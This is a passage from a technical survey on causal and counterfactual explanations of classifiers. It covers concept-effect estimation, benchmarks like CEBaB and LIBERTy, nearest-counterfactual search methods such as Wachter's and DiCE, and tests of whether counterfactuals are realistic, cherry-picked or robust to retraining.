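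Mertes and colleagues tested alterfactuals on 113 people with an imaginary AI that detected forged documents. It called a document forged if it had 50 words or fewer, or if it had 51 to 150 words and was on light or medium parchment. The year of creation never mattered. People who saw alterfactuals were better at judging which features were relevant than people who saw counterfactuals, both kinds of explanation, or neither. They were not significantly better at predicting the AI's decisions. The study is less convincing than its sample size suggests because Mertes and colleagues moved anyone who never opened an explanation into the no-explanation group, so the groups were no longer random. The statistics for the satisfaction test also imply that only 45 people remained in the three explanation groups combined.

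One unchanged output shows only that one change had no effect on one input. Mertes and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that an alterfactual could establish that a credit model is fair with respect to skin colour. In their own example, a 40-word document on dark parchment stays "forged" when the parchment becomes light, but parchment colour would decide the outcome for a 100-word document. A broader conclusion requires repeating the edit across many inputs.

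### The average effect of a concept

Repeating the edit leads naturally to an average. A concept is a property that people can name, such as gender or the quality of the food in a restaurant review, and it may be spread over many words or pixels. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the average causal effect of a concept *C* on a model's output *f*(*X*) as

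E[*f*(*X*) | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f*(*X*) | do(*C* = 0)].

E is the average over inputs, and "do" marks an intervention. The formula therefore compares the average output when the concept is added to every input with the average when it is removed from every input. It does not compare the inputs that happened to have the concept with those that didn't.

Goyal and colleagues use pictures of red and green bars to show why it matters to change one feature at a time. A classifier labelled each bar as horizontal or vertical. In one dataset, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red. Recolouring the bars had no effect on the output, so the true effect of colour was 0.00. But comparing the outputs for red and green bars gave 0.21. Red bars were more often horizontal, so even a classifier that ignored colour would output "horizontal" more often for them. When 99% of horizontal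 bars and 1% of vertical bars were red, the classifier did use colour. The true effect was 0.58, but the comparison gave 1.00.

A concept like "male" is harder to change than a colour. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a model that generates images from a short numerical code. Their model also took the class and the concept as inputs, so they could keep the code, switch the concept and get a pair of images. When they generated both images from random codes, the estimate in the 99%–1% case was 0.59, almost exactly right. When they encoded a real image and generated only its counterpart, as one would to explain a particular decision, the estimate was just 0.30. This second method did much better on photographs of celebrities with and without blond hair, but the reference values there came from another image generator.

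They also recommend two checks on the generator. Changing the class should have a large effect, and changing a meaningless random label should have none. On a set of coloured digits, changing the class had an effect of 0.152, against an expected maximum of about 0.2, and changing the random label had an effect of 0.003. As with contrast sets, failing such a check is more informative than passing it.

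*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark for text built from human edits. Workers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing one aspect at a time (food, service, ambiance or noise), which expanded the collection to 15,089 texts. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The difference between a model's outputs for the two texts is the effect of food quality on its output for that review, and the mean of these differences estimates the average effect.

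Abraham and colleagues used these differences to evaluate methods that estimate concept effects without seeing the edited reviews. Their baseline was a simple form of matching. To estimate the effect of bad food on the lobster review, it takes the model's output for a real review by someone else with bad food, good ambiance and bad service, and subtracts the model's output for the original. Most of the more sophisticated methods could not beat this baseline, even though the two reviews it compares may differ in length, style and much else.

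*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) improves on both approaches with two methods. The first prompts a large language model to change one concept in the text while keeping related concepts the same. It works very well, but running a large model for every explanation takes a lot of computation. The second uses the large model only during training, to learn a representation of texts in which good matches lie close together. Finding a match then takes little computation, and this method still beat many of the alternatives.

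The newest benchmark is *LIBERTy*, by Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), who object that CEBaB's reviews are short and simple, and that its human edits only approximate the text that would have existed if the concept had been different. They therefore built the whole process that produces the text. A structural causal model sets the concepts, and a language model writes a text from them using a template and a persona. To make a counterfactual, they change one concept, keep the template, persona and random values fixed, recompute everything that depends on the changed concept, and have the language model write the text again. The three datasets cover disease detection, CV screening and workplace violence.

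CEBaB's editors hold the other aspects constant. In LIBERTy, if education affects work experience, changing a candidate's education can also change their experience, so the effect of education includes both. It also includes any patterns the language model introduces when it writes the texts. If the model described one group of candidates more warmly, the difference in tone would count as part of the concept's effect. The reference values are exact for these artificial texts, but the effects may differ for real CVs.

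Toker and colleagues also introduce order-faithfulness, the share of comparisons in which an explanation ranks two changes correctly. Suppose more experience raises the probability of "qualified" by 0.30 and more education raises it by 0.10. An explanation that scores them 5 and 2 has the right order even though its scale is arbitrary. Matching with representations from a model fine-tuned on the dataset did best overall, but every approach left a lot of room for improvement. Toker and colleagues also found that some language models, including GPT-4o, barely responded to changes in demographic concepts. They think training intended to reduce bias may explain this.

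### When nobody can edit the inputs

Sometimes an auditor has only past inputs and the model's outputs for them. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, try to recover a causal graph of the model's behaviour from such data. Their variables are the model's output and a set of features that people can recognise in each image. The FCI algorithm tests which of these variables remain associated once others are known. The results can indicate that a feature causes the output or that the two share a hidden cause, but they can also be inconclusive.

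One simulation used 5,000 images containing bars, circles and rectangles. Vertical bars and circles determined the correct answer, and circles also made rectangles more likely. A neural network was trained on the images, and circles were then deliberately left off the list of features. The algorithm still identified vertical bars as a possible cause of the network's output. It also correctly concluded that rectangles were associated with the output only through something missing from the list.

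Sani and colleagues then applied the method to real images. For a network that sorts birds into nine groups, the most stable causes across repeated samples of the data were wing shape and wing pattern. For a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, they were effusion (fluid around the lungs), infiltration and partial lung collapse, as recorded in radiologists' reports. Sani and colleagues found it reassuring that these findings are relevant to pneumonia. But a graph can make medical sense and still be wrong about what causes the network's predictions, and the X-ray analysis used only 239 images.

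The method also depends on the list of features and on the assumption that causal effects don't cancel out exactly in the data. Sani and colleagues suggest checking such a graph by editing the images, for example by adding a realistic effusion to a healthy chest X-ray and running the network again.

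## Searching for the smallest change that alters the output

Editing inputs by hand tests only the features that someone already suspects. To find others, researchers usually fix the foil and have an algorithm search for the input nearest to the original that produces it. The result depends heavily on how distance is defined.

### Measuring distance

The refused loan applicant could have got approval with £10,000 more income, £5,000 more savings or one missed payment fewer. These changes are in different units, so comparing them requires a common scale. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much the feature varies between people:

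distance = sum over features of |new value − original value| / MAD

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of each person's distance from the median. If five applicants have savings of 0, 5, 12, 22 and 60, the median is 12, the distances are 12, 7, 0, 10 and 48, and the MAD is 10. If the richest applicant had savings of 600 instead, the MAD would still be 10, but the standard deviation would grow about elevenfold.

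Suppose the MAD is 8 for income and 1 for missed payments. Here are the distances for two possible MADs for savings.

| Change | Savings MAD of 10 | Savings MAD of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 40 to 50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Savings from 5 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Missed payments from 1 to 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A method that reports one answer would report savings in the first case and the missed payment in the second. The scoring rule is the same in both columns and only the other customers differ, so two lenders with identical models could give the same applicant different explanations. Both explanations would be true, but neither should be called the sole reason for the refusal.

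If more than half of the applicants have no missed payments, the MAD for missed payments is zero and the distance is undefined, so someone has to pick another scale. A feature that varies a lot between people can also still be hard for any one of them to change. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, similarly point out that getting another degree is hard, however common degrees are in the data.

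Adding up absolute changes tends to give counterfactuals that alter few features. With a savings MAD of 10, the nearest approved application differs only in savings. If we square the scaled changes before adding them, the nearest approved application has about £1,380 more income and about £4,310 more savings, because squaring means that one large change adds more to the distance than two smaller ones.

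Wachter and colleagues found a more extreme case in a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), entrance exam score and race. They asked what would have given each student an average prediction. For a white student with a GPA of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the answer depended heavily on the distance:

| Distance | GPA | Exam score |
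|---|---|---|
| Squared changes, no scaling | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The first answer is impossible because a GPA normally can't go much above 4. GPAs have a much smaller range than exam scores, so without scaling, even an absurdly large jump in GPA counts as a small change.

### Running the search

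Training holds the inputs fixed and adjusts the model's internal numbers. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse, holding the model *f* fixed and adjusting a copy *x′* of the original input *x* to solve

min over *x′*, max over λ: λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*).

The first term is the squared gap between the model's output and the target output *y′*, and the second is the distance from the original input. The weight λ sets how much closing the gap matters relative to staying close to the original. Taken literally, the "max" makes the objective infinite if any gap remains. In practice, one solves the problem with a modest λ, then repeatedly raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to the target.

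In the loan example, suppose only savings can change, their MAD is 10 and the target score is 4. If λ is 0.25 or less, the best solution is to leave the application unchanged. With λ = 1, the search adds 3.75 to savings and the score rises to 3.75. With λ = 10 the score is 3.975, and with λ = 100 it is 3.9975. The score approaches 4 but never reaches it, so the lender would still refuse all of these applications. This is one reason to run the model on the final answer and to aim slightly past the threshold.

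The squared gap also penalises overshooting. Removing the missed payment gives a score of 5, which is as far from the target as the original 3. That makes sense if the foil is a particular score, but the applicant only needs a score of at least 4. Mothilal and colleagues therefore use a hinge loss, which in their formula is zero once the model gives the foil a probability of about 73% or more. Because of this threshold, the search may go a little beyond the nearest input that flips the decision.

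Each step of the search uses the gradient, the rate at which the objective changes with each feature. The search can get stuck at an input that is better than everything close to it but isn't the best overall. Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result. They suggest that the other results can serve as alternative explanations.

A gradient-based search can also set features to impossible values. In the loan example, removing half a missed payment would raise the score to 4 at a distance of only 0.5, the same distance as the extra savings. The law school data codes race as 0 or 1, and the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with race set to 0 and once with it set to 1, then taking the nearer answer. For both Black students in their examples, the answer then included changing their race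 to white, which shows that the prediction depended on race. An answer that left race unchanged would not have shown that the prediction was independent of race, because it describes only one way of changing the output.

### Removing words from a document

Text is harder to search with gradients because a word is either present or absent. A few years before Wachter and colleagues, Martens and Provost proposed a simpler approach in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*. They define an explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal changes the document's predicted class. Their main application was keeping advertisements off objectionable web pages. In one example, a page is no longer classified as adult content if the words "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult" are removed. "Welcome" makes sense in this list because adult sites often open with a page that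 welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age.

A set of removed words is "minimal" here if every word in it is needed to change the output, even if a smaller set would also work. Suppose a classifier flags a page as gambling if its word weights add up to at least 4, and the page contains "casino" (3), "poker" (2), "bets" (2) and "welcome" (1). Removing "casino" and "poker" leaves a total of 3, so the page is no longer flagged. Removing "poker", "bets" and "welcome" also leaves 3, and putting any of them back would get the page flagged again. Both sets are minimal, but a user would probably prefer the smaller one.

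Word removal suits long documents, because the explanation mentions only a few words from a vocabulary of thousands. It can also be precise in short ones. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of deleting "not" from "The movie is not that bad", which changes the classification from positive to negative. But according to Wachter and colleagues, the method doesn't easily extend to adding words or to continuous variables, so while it can explain why a page was flagged, it usually can't explain what an unflagged page lacks. Later text-editing tools such as MiCE replace words instead of just deleting them.

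### Finding several different answers

An explanation about savings is not much help to an applicant who can't save any more. Mothilal and colleagues' method, DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), searches for *k* answers at once. It minimises

(1/*k*) Σ loss(*f*(*cᵢ*), *y*) + (λ₁/*k*) Σ *d*(*cᵢ*, *x*) − λ₂ det(*K*),

where the *cᵢ* are the answers and *y* is the foil. The first two terms are averages of the hinge loss and of the distance from the original. The last term rewards diversity. Each entry of the matrix *K* is 1/(1 + the distance between two of the answers), and det(*K*) is its determinant. For two answers at a distance *D* from each other, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + *D*)². It is zero if the answers are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

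Below, we apply the formula to three pairs of answers for the loan applicant. We use the distances from the first example and Mothilal and colleagues' weights (λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1). We omit the loss term because all the answers lead to approval.

| Pair of answers | Average distance from original | Diversity | Total (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings +5, or savings +6 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
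| Savings +5, or income +10 | 0.875 | 0.87 | −0.43 |
| Savings +5, or no missed payment | 0.75 | 0.84 | −0.47 |

Without the diversity term, the two near-identical suggestions about savings would win. With it, the applicant learns about both savings and the missed payment.

DiCE also lets users limit the range of a feature or list the features that may change. An optional last step reduces the number of changes by restoring slightly altered continuous features to their original values, as long as the decision stays flipped.

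In the original tests, on four datasets about income, credit and bail, nearly all of DiCE's answers were valid and distinct, even when Mothilal and colleagues asked for ten. Restarting a single-answer search from random points produced more duplicates or failures as they asked for more answers. DiCE's diverse answers were also further from the original inputs. Some were useless as advice but informative about the model, such as the answer that one bail applicant would have got bail if he or she had been Caucasian.

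### What is present and what is missing

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Contrastive Explanations Method, which separates additions from deletions. A *pertinent negative* is a minimal set of features whose absence is necessary for the current label. A *pertinent positive* is a minimal set of features that is enough by itself to produce the label. The terms come from medicine. If a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills, a doctor will probably diagnose flu. The cough, cold and fever are pertinent positives. Sputum and chills are pertinent negatives, because their presence would suggest pneumonia. In an example with handwritten digits, a network labels an image "3" partly because a short horizontal line is missing at the top, and adding the line changes the label to "5".

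To find a pertinent negative, the method searches for an addition δ that minimises

*c* × loss + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖*x* + δ − AE(*x* + δ)‖₂².

The loss is the score of the original label minus the highest score among the other labels, and it stops falling once the other label leads by a chosen margin. The next two terms keep the addition small and confined to few features. AE is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short code and reconstructs the input from it. It usually reconstructs inputs that resemble its training data well and others badly, so the last term discourages unrealistic answers. Dhurandhar and colleagues left this term out for brain scans, because they had too few scans to train a good autoencoder, and for invoices, because almost any combination of values seemed plausible.

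The search for a pertinent positive is similar, but it looks for a small part of the input that still gets the input's original label when everything else is blank. A pertinent positive is not a counterfactual explanation, since the output stays the same.

This method suits images like handwritten digits, where "absent" has an obvious meaning (a black pixel). It is less suited to the loan application. A form with zeros everywhere scores 0 and would be refused, so the pertinent positive for a refusal is empty. A search for a pertinent negative would also overlook the missed payment, because it only considers additions, not removals.

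The user also cannot choose the foil, because the loss accepts any other label. To find out why the digit is a "3" rather than an "8", the user would have to replace "the highest score of any other label" in the loss with the score for "8".

### Exact solvers and generative models

An exact solver can prove that no nearer counterfactual exists, which a gradient search can't do. In the loan example, a user would have the solver minimise the distance, subject to a score of at least 4, a whole number of missed payments and any other constraints. The solver can also prove that there is no counterfactual at all, whereas a failed gradient search leaves the user unsure whether one exists. For example, if savings and missed payments are fixed and income can't exceed 45, the best possible score is 3.5, below the required 4.

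Decision trees are particularly easy to search exactly. Each path through a tree is a list of conditions, so a program can go through every path that ends in the foil and find the smallest change that satisfies its conditions. Larger models are much harder, and *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) warns that the time an exact method needs can grow exponentially. An exact method also guarantees the smallest change only under the chosen distance, so it wouldn't settle whether the loan applicant should hear about savings or the missed payment.

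The smallest change that flips an image classifier's output often consists of tiny, scattered edits to pixels that people can barely see. Wachter and colleagues describe the resulting image, called an adversarial example, as essentially a counterfactual, but a user learns very little from it.

Generative methods try to avoid these answers by searching among the outputs of a generative model. For images, an encoder turns the original into a short code, the search adjusts the code, and a decoder turns it back into an image for the classifier to label. Because the decoder has learned to produce realistic images, changing the code is more likely to alter a recognisable part of the picture. The method works only as well as the decoder does, and Ahmed and colleagues note that decoding categories accurately is difficult. For text, a language model can propose rewrites, and the search keeps the one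 closest to the original that gives the foil.

*Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) applies a related idea to measurements over time, such as heart traces. It trains a policy to generate the changes instead of solving a new optimisation problem for each input. The resulting counterfactuals are further from the original input than those from Wachter and colleagues' method, but look more like real data.

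### Choosing a method

The best method depends first on what access the user has to the model.

| Situation | Suitable search | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients are available | Follow gradients, as DiCE does | May miss the nearest answer |
| Only outputs are available | Try random or step-by-step changes | Can need a huge number of runs |
| The model is small and proof matters | Exact solver | Can be extremely slow |
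| Inputs are images or other complex data | Adjust a generative model's code | Depends on the quality of the generator |
| Answers must resemble past cases | Search among real inputs that got the foil | Needs plenty of varied data |
| Inputs are long documents | Remove words | Can't show what is missing |

When only the model's outputs are available, it often helps to search in two steps. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes a method called CFNOW that first finds any input that gives the foil, however far from the original, and then refines it. Another option is to fit a simple surrogate model to the outputs near the original input and search that instead. The result depends on how well the surrogate matches the real model, so it's important to test it on the real model.

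The user also has to decide which features may change. When the goal is to advise an applicant, it makes sense to lock the missed payment, because it has already happened. The search does not settle what the applicant should do, because changing an entry is not the same as changing its cause. In an audit, locking features can be a serious mistake. If Wachter and colleagues had locked race in the law school data, their search could not have revealed that the model used it.

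The user also chooses how closely the answers must resemble real inputs and how many to return. Closer resemblance usually requires a larger change. One answer is easier to read than five, but as the loan example shows, it may depend more on the distance measure than on the model. I expect most users would be better off with two or three answers that change different features.

### How the methods compare

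Ahmed and colleagues tested 27 methods on four datasets, using up to 50 inputs per dataset, all of which had received an unfavourable prediction. Here are some of their results for a small neural network that predicts whether borrowers will default. The time is the total for the whole batch.

| Method | Type of search | Valid answers | Features changed (of 20) | Distance | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
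| Wachter | Gradient | 70% | 7.9 | 0.17 | 37.7 |
| DiCE | Gradient, diverse answers | 100% | 7.8 | 1.08 | 348.9 |
| CVAS | Surrogate model | 82% | 1.0 | 0.31 | 1.7 |
| GS | Random sampling | 100% | 4.2 | 1.80 | 5.6 |
| FACE | Past cases | 90% | 6.4 | 0.47 | 1.2 |
| ProPlace | Constraint solving | 100% | 6.2 | 0.65 | 91.3 |
| C-CHVAE | Generative | 100% | 11.9 | 2.11 | 0.8 |

Wachter and colleagues' method found the closest answers in this table but failed for 15 of the 50 inputs. Its average distance covers only the successes, so it would be too low if the failed inputs were the ones that needed the largest changes. On a linear model, the method succeeded every time and took 0.8 seconds. ProPlace uses a solver, but its answers aren't the nearest because they must also remain valid under small changes to the model. Ahmed and colleagues mostly used each method's published settings, so careful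 tuning could change the ranking.

C-CHVAE, which uses a generative model, produced counterfactuals that were far from the original inputs and, surprisingly, further from the training data than those from Wachter and colleagues' method. The average distance to the five nearest training examples was 0.90 for C-CHVAE, 0.21 for Wachter and colleagues' method, and 0.04 for CFVAE, another generative method. Using a generative model therefore doesn't guarantee realistic counterfactuals, at least by this measure.

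C-CHVAE did better in *CEL*, the other large benchmark from 2026. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets and found that C-CHVAE's answers fitted the data well. The two benchmarks share some datasets, including a version of the credit data in the table above, but they measure realism differently. Furman and colleagues estimated how probable each answer was instead of measuring its distance from real examples, which may explain some of the disagreement. Like Ahmed and colleagues, they found that no method was best overall. Average times ranged from under a second for Wachter and colleagues' method to over 470 seconds for CEGP, the slowest.

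Furman and colleagues also tested methods that look for general changes to flip the decision for many people. On an income dataset, the changes found by one of these methods, AReS, flipped the decision for only 17% of inputs. GLANCE, which allows different changes for different groups, made up most of the shortfall.

In a separate test, Ahmed and colleagues let methods return five answers for each input. On German credit data with a neural network, DiCE's answers were about four times as far from each other as those of another method, Diverse Dist., but also about five times as far from the original input. DiCE took 438 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for Diverse Dist.

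Comparing methods by average distance can be misleading when their success rates differ. *Multi-SpaCE* (2025), which deals with time series, reports that a method called Glacier had a good average distance on a set of heart recordings, but 83% of its answers were invalid and were left out of the average. On a standard dataset, *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) reports an average distance of 1.07 for its own method, which succeeded every time, and 0.54 for Glacier, which succeeded only 36% of the time.

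Papers differ even on what "valid" means. In most of this work, an answer is valid if the model outputs the foil for it. *TabChange* (2026) instead counts an answer as valid only if it satisfies the dataset's constraints and no competing method found a closer one, so adding a better competitor to the comparison can lower a method's validity.

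## Checking whether a counterfactual can be trusted

Even when running the model on a counterfactual confirms that the decision flips, the explanation can mislead in several ways, each of which needs its own test. The changed input may be unlike any real case, other counterfactuals may be just as good, or the counterfactual may stop working when the lender retrains the model. The lender may even have trained the model to make the results of counterfactual searches look good.

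### Is the changed input realistic?

For inputs far from its training data, a classifier's output may depend mostly on accidents of training. Some unrealistic counterfactuals are easy to spot, such as one with half a missed payment. Others combine ordinary values in an impossible way, such as an age of 19 with 20 years of work experience.

A quick test is to measure how isolated the counterfactual is. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) find the nearest real case that the model correctly assigned to the foil. They then divide the counterfactual's distance from that case by the case's distance from its own nearest neighbour of the same kind. If the first distance is 0.9 and the second is 0.3, the ratio is 3. They count a counterfactual as an outlier if its ratio is above 1.

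A complicated model can also have a small region where it approves applicants, surrounded by refusals and containing no real approved applicant. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) therefore call a counterfactual justified only if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example with the same output, without crossing a decision boundary. To test this, they generate many points around the counterfactual, keep those with the same output, and link any two that are very close together. If no chain of links reaches such an example, they widen the area and try again.

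They applied this idea to four datasets, mostly with random forests (models that combine many decision trees). Depending on the dataset and model, between 29% and 81% of test inputs had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. Even on inputs where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified, three existing search methods gave justified answers 63% to 100% of the time. The worst results came from a small dataset of iris flowers. On criminal recidivism data, at least 94% of the answers were justified.

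An unrealistic input can pass this test. A logistic regression can't have isolated pockets, so a counterfactual with half a missed payment would pass. Laugel and colleagues also mention early experiments suggesting that adversarial examples pass.

If a counterfactual fails either test, the usual remedy is to search again with limits on the allowed values or a penalty for unrealistic inputs. Another remedy is to return a real past case, which *Natural Example-Based Explainability* describes as plausible by definition.

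### Is it an adversarial example?

Many attacks that produce adversarial examples solve the same problem as a counterfactual search. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the answers are identical. For a linear model and ordinary straight-line distance, Wachter and colleagues' method and two well-known attacks, C&W and DeepFool, can all be set to change each feature by

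(score gap × feature's weight) / sum of squared weights.

For the refused loan applicant, the gap is 1 and the squared weights add up to 0.1² + 2² + 0.2² = 4.05. The resulting explanation, 0.49 fewer missed payments, £25 more income and £49 more savings, closes the gap exactly but is useless to the applicant.

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared counterfactual methods on real data about bail and income. They ranked the features by how much each method changed them, then calculated the correlation between the rankings. The average correlation was between 0.90 and 1.00 for pairs of methods that both followed gradients or both used a generative model. These tests let every feature change. Locking features such as age, as lenders often would, could make the counterfactuals less alike.

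Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and that the difference is whether the changed features mean something to people, as income does and a faint pattern spread over hundreds of pixels does not. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, replies that attacks also work on features with clear meanings. For example, a loan applicant might get approved by claiming to have two more pets than she has.

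Freiesleben distinguishes adversarial examples from other counterfactuals mainly by whether the model is wrong about the changed input. A perfect classifier of handwritten digits would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. The nearest image to a particular "3" that it would call a "9" is a counterfactual, but the classifier is right about it because the image really is a 9.

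The second, less important criterion is closeness. An adversarial attack can succeed without making the smallest possible change, but a counterfactual explanation that changes more than necessary may point to the wrong feature. If it changes both savings and gender when changing savings alone would have been enough, gender will seem to matter even if the model doesn't use it.

Freiesleben's main criterion seems the most useful in practice, because an expert can apply it by asking what the output *should* be for the changed input. If an altered "3" still looks like a 3 to everyone, the search has found an error in the model. The criterion is harder to apply to loans, since nobody knows whether a hypothetical applicant would repay. It also doesn't cover inputs that have no correct label, such as an application with half a missed payment.

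### Are there other answers just as good?

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) compares ten counterfactual algorithms on one applicant from an Australian credit dataset and finds that their explanations vary widely. All of the explanations can be true, but whoever picks one decides what the applicant learns. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) warn in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that such explanations give decision makers unchecked power.

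Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, show how easy it is to abuse this power. They call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the best one under the provider's own ranking. In one example, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Two of the possible answers are:

- an income of €28,000, and being a man
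- an income of €26,000, a permanent job, and being 31

The first answer changes fewer features, so it ranks higher if the lender counts the number of changes. The second ranks higher on a standard measure of distance. A lender who wants to hide the role of gender can look at both answers and then announce the measure that favours the second.

An auditor would struggle to notice that a provider was withholding certain counterfactuals. Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider who claimed to minimise the number of changes but secretly avoided any counterfactual that altered sex, relationship or marital status. The provider used a version of DiCE that tries random changes. Even with the full code and random seeds, an auditor who checked the first 10 cases would have found nothing wrong. Checking 100 cases would have exposed 8 counterfactuals that were worse than an available alternative.

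Without the seeds, the quality of the counterfactuals is a poor guide to whether the method was barred from changing sensitive features. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the restricted version needed fewer changes on average, because the method stops at the first edits that flip the prediction and the restriction sometimes kept it from making unnecessary ones. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the method, ranking and seeds in advance. But an auditor who suspects gender discrimination and can query the model can test for it more directly by editing gender and checking whether the prediction changes.

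Showing several counterfactuals makes it harder to hide things. Wachter and colleagues argue that a diverse set is often more informative than the single closest counterfactual, and a developer looking for faults will usually want as many as possible. The main objection is that a long list leaves the user to choose, a problem that *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) calls choice overload. A lender may also worry that showing many counterfactuals reveals too much about its model. A sensible compromise is to give applicants a few different counterfactuals and auditors the full set. A lender can cherry-pick even a short list, so the auditor also needs to know how the lender chose it.

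Answers can differ between models too. Suppose a second model, just as accurate as the lender's, uses the rule

score = income/8 − 2 × missed payments + savings/20.

The second model also refuses the applicant, with a score of 3.25. Raising savings from 5 to 10 is enough for approval by the first model, but the second would give a score of only 3.5 and refuse again. Raising income to 50 is enough for both models.

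*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) measured how common this problem is. One experiment used 24 linear models with similar accuracy on German credit data and limited how far each applicant's features could move. Within that limit, an average of 92.5% of applicants could get a favorable decision from a given model. Only 64.4% could get one from every model by making a different change for each, and 57.2% could do so with a single change. When the limit was two and a half times as large, a single change worked for at least 99.7%.

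A counterfactual explanation of a loan refusal describes only the lender's model, so disagreement from other models doesn't make it false. But the disagreement casts doubt on the refusal itself. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), Black, Raghavan and Barocas call this a "crisis of justifiability": if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan, the applicant has grounds to ask why the lender used the one that refused it.

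### Will the answer still work after retraining?

An applicant who is told that another £5,000 in savings would get their loan approved may need a year to save it, and the lender may have a new model by then. One way to test whether the counterfactual would still hold is to retrain the model several times and check whether each new version approves the applicant with the extra £5,000.

The most thorough comparison so far is by Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*. They tested six methods designed to survive model changes, plus Wachter and colleagues' method and a method that returns a real past case. For each of four datasets they trained five neural networks, then made 200 altered versions of each network. Here are some results for APΔS, a method designed for small changes to a model's internal numbers:

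| Change to the model | Test predictions that changed, all datasets | APΔS answers still valid, breast cancer data |
|---|---|---|
| Small random changes to its internal numbers | 0.95% | 94% |
| Retraining from a new random starting point | 4.57% | 11% |
| Different network size | 4.69% | 16% |

A model can change under 5% of its predictions and still invalidate nearly 90% of the counterfactuals. Most test cases are far from the decision boundary, but a nearest counterfactual is just past it, so even a slight shift of the boundary can invalidate it. APΔS always gave the closest counterfactuals of any method. Wachter and colleagues' method was also fragile, with only 50% of its counterfactuals remaining valid when the model was retrained from a new starting point on the same data.

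Jabbari found the same weakness. On an income dataset, one method looked for the smallest change that gave the desired prediction on all 12 neural networks. It always found one, but only 2% of its answers also worked on all 50 new networks. Another method moved each input as far past the decision boundary as the limit on changes allowed, and all its answers worked on the new networks.

Some methods offer formal guarantees. For example, suppose the lender might lower the weight on savings from 1/5 to anything down to 1/6, but will change nothing else in its rule. An applicant with savings of 10 could then score as little as 3.67 and be refused. With savings of 12, the applicant would score at least 4 for every weight in that range, so approval is guaranteed. The guarantee does not hold if the lender switches to the second model above, which would give that applicant 3.6.

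Real guarantees have the same kind of limit. The RNCE method certifies its answers against every change to the network's internal numbers within a small range. Other methods give only a probabilistic guarantee. For example, *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026) requires the model to be confident about the answer and its prediction to have low variance. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes other guarantees, which cover randomness in retraining or shifts in future data. Anyone relying on a guarantee should check that it covers the kind of update the lender is likely to make.

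In Kostrzewa and Zięba's tests, RNCE did well even outside its guarantee, with at least 95% of its counterfactuals surviving every kind of change. RobX did best, with at least 99.4% surviving. It moves a counterfactual towards a training example around which the model's output is stable, which takes it further from the original input. On one credit dataset, a stricter setting of RobX increased the average distance from 0.96 to 1.37 without making the counterfactuals noticeably more robust.

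Keeping counterfactuals close to real data helps, but it isn't enough. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, found that counterfactuals supported by data were more robust across equally good models than those that changed the input as little as possible, though they required larger changes. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's tests, however, returning the nearest real case was 12 to 18 percentage points less robust than the best methods on three of the four datasets.

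Robustness scores can also leave out counterfactuals that were invalid to begin with. On wine data, 93.1% of the valid counterfactuals from a method called ROAR-LIME stayed valid after the model changed. But only 72.8% of its counterfactuals were valid before the change, so 67.8% were valid both before and after.

### Does a small nudge change the answer?

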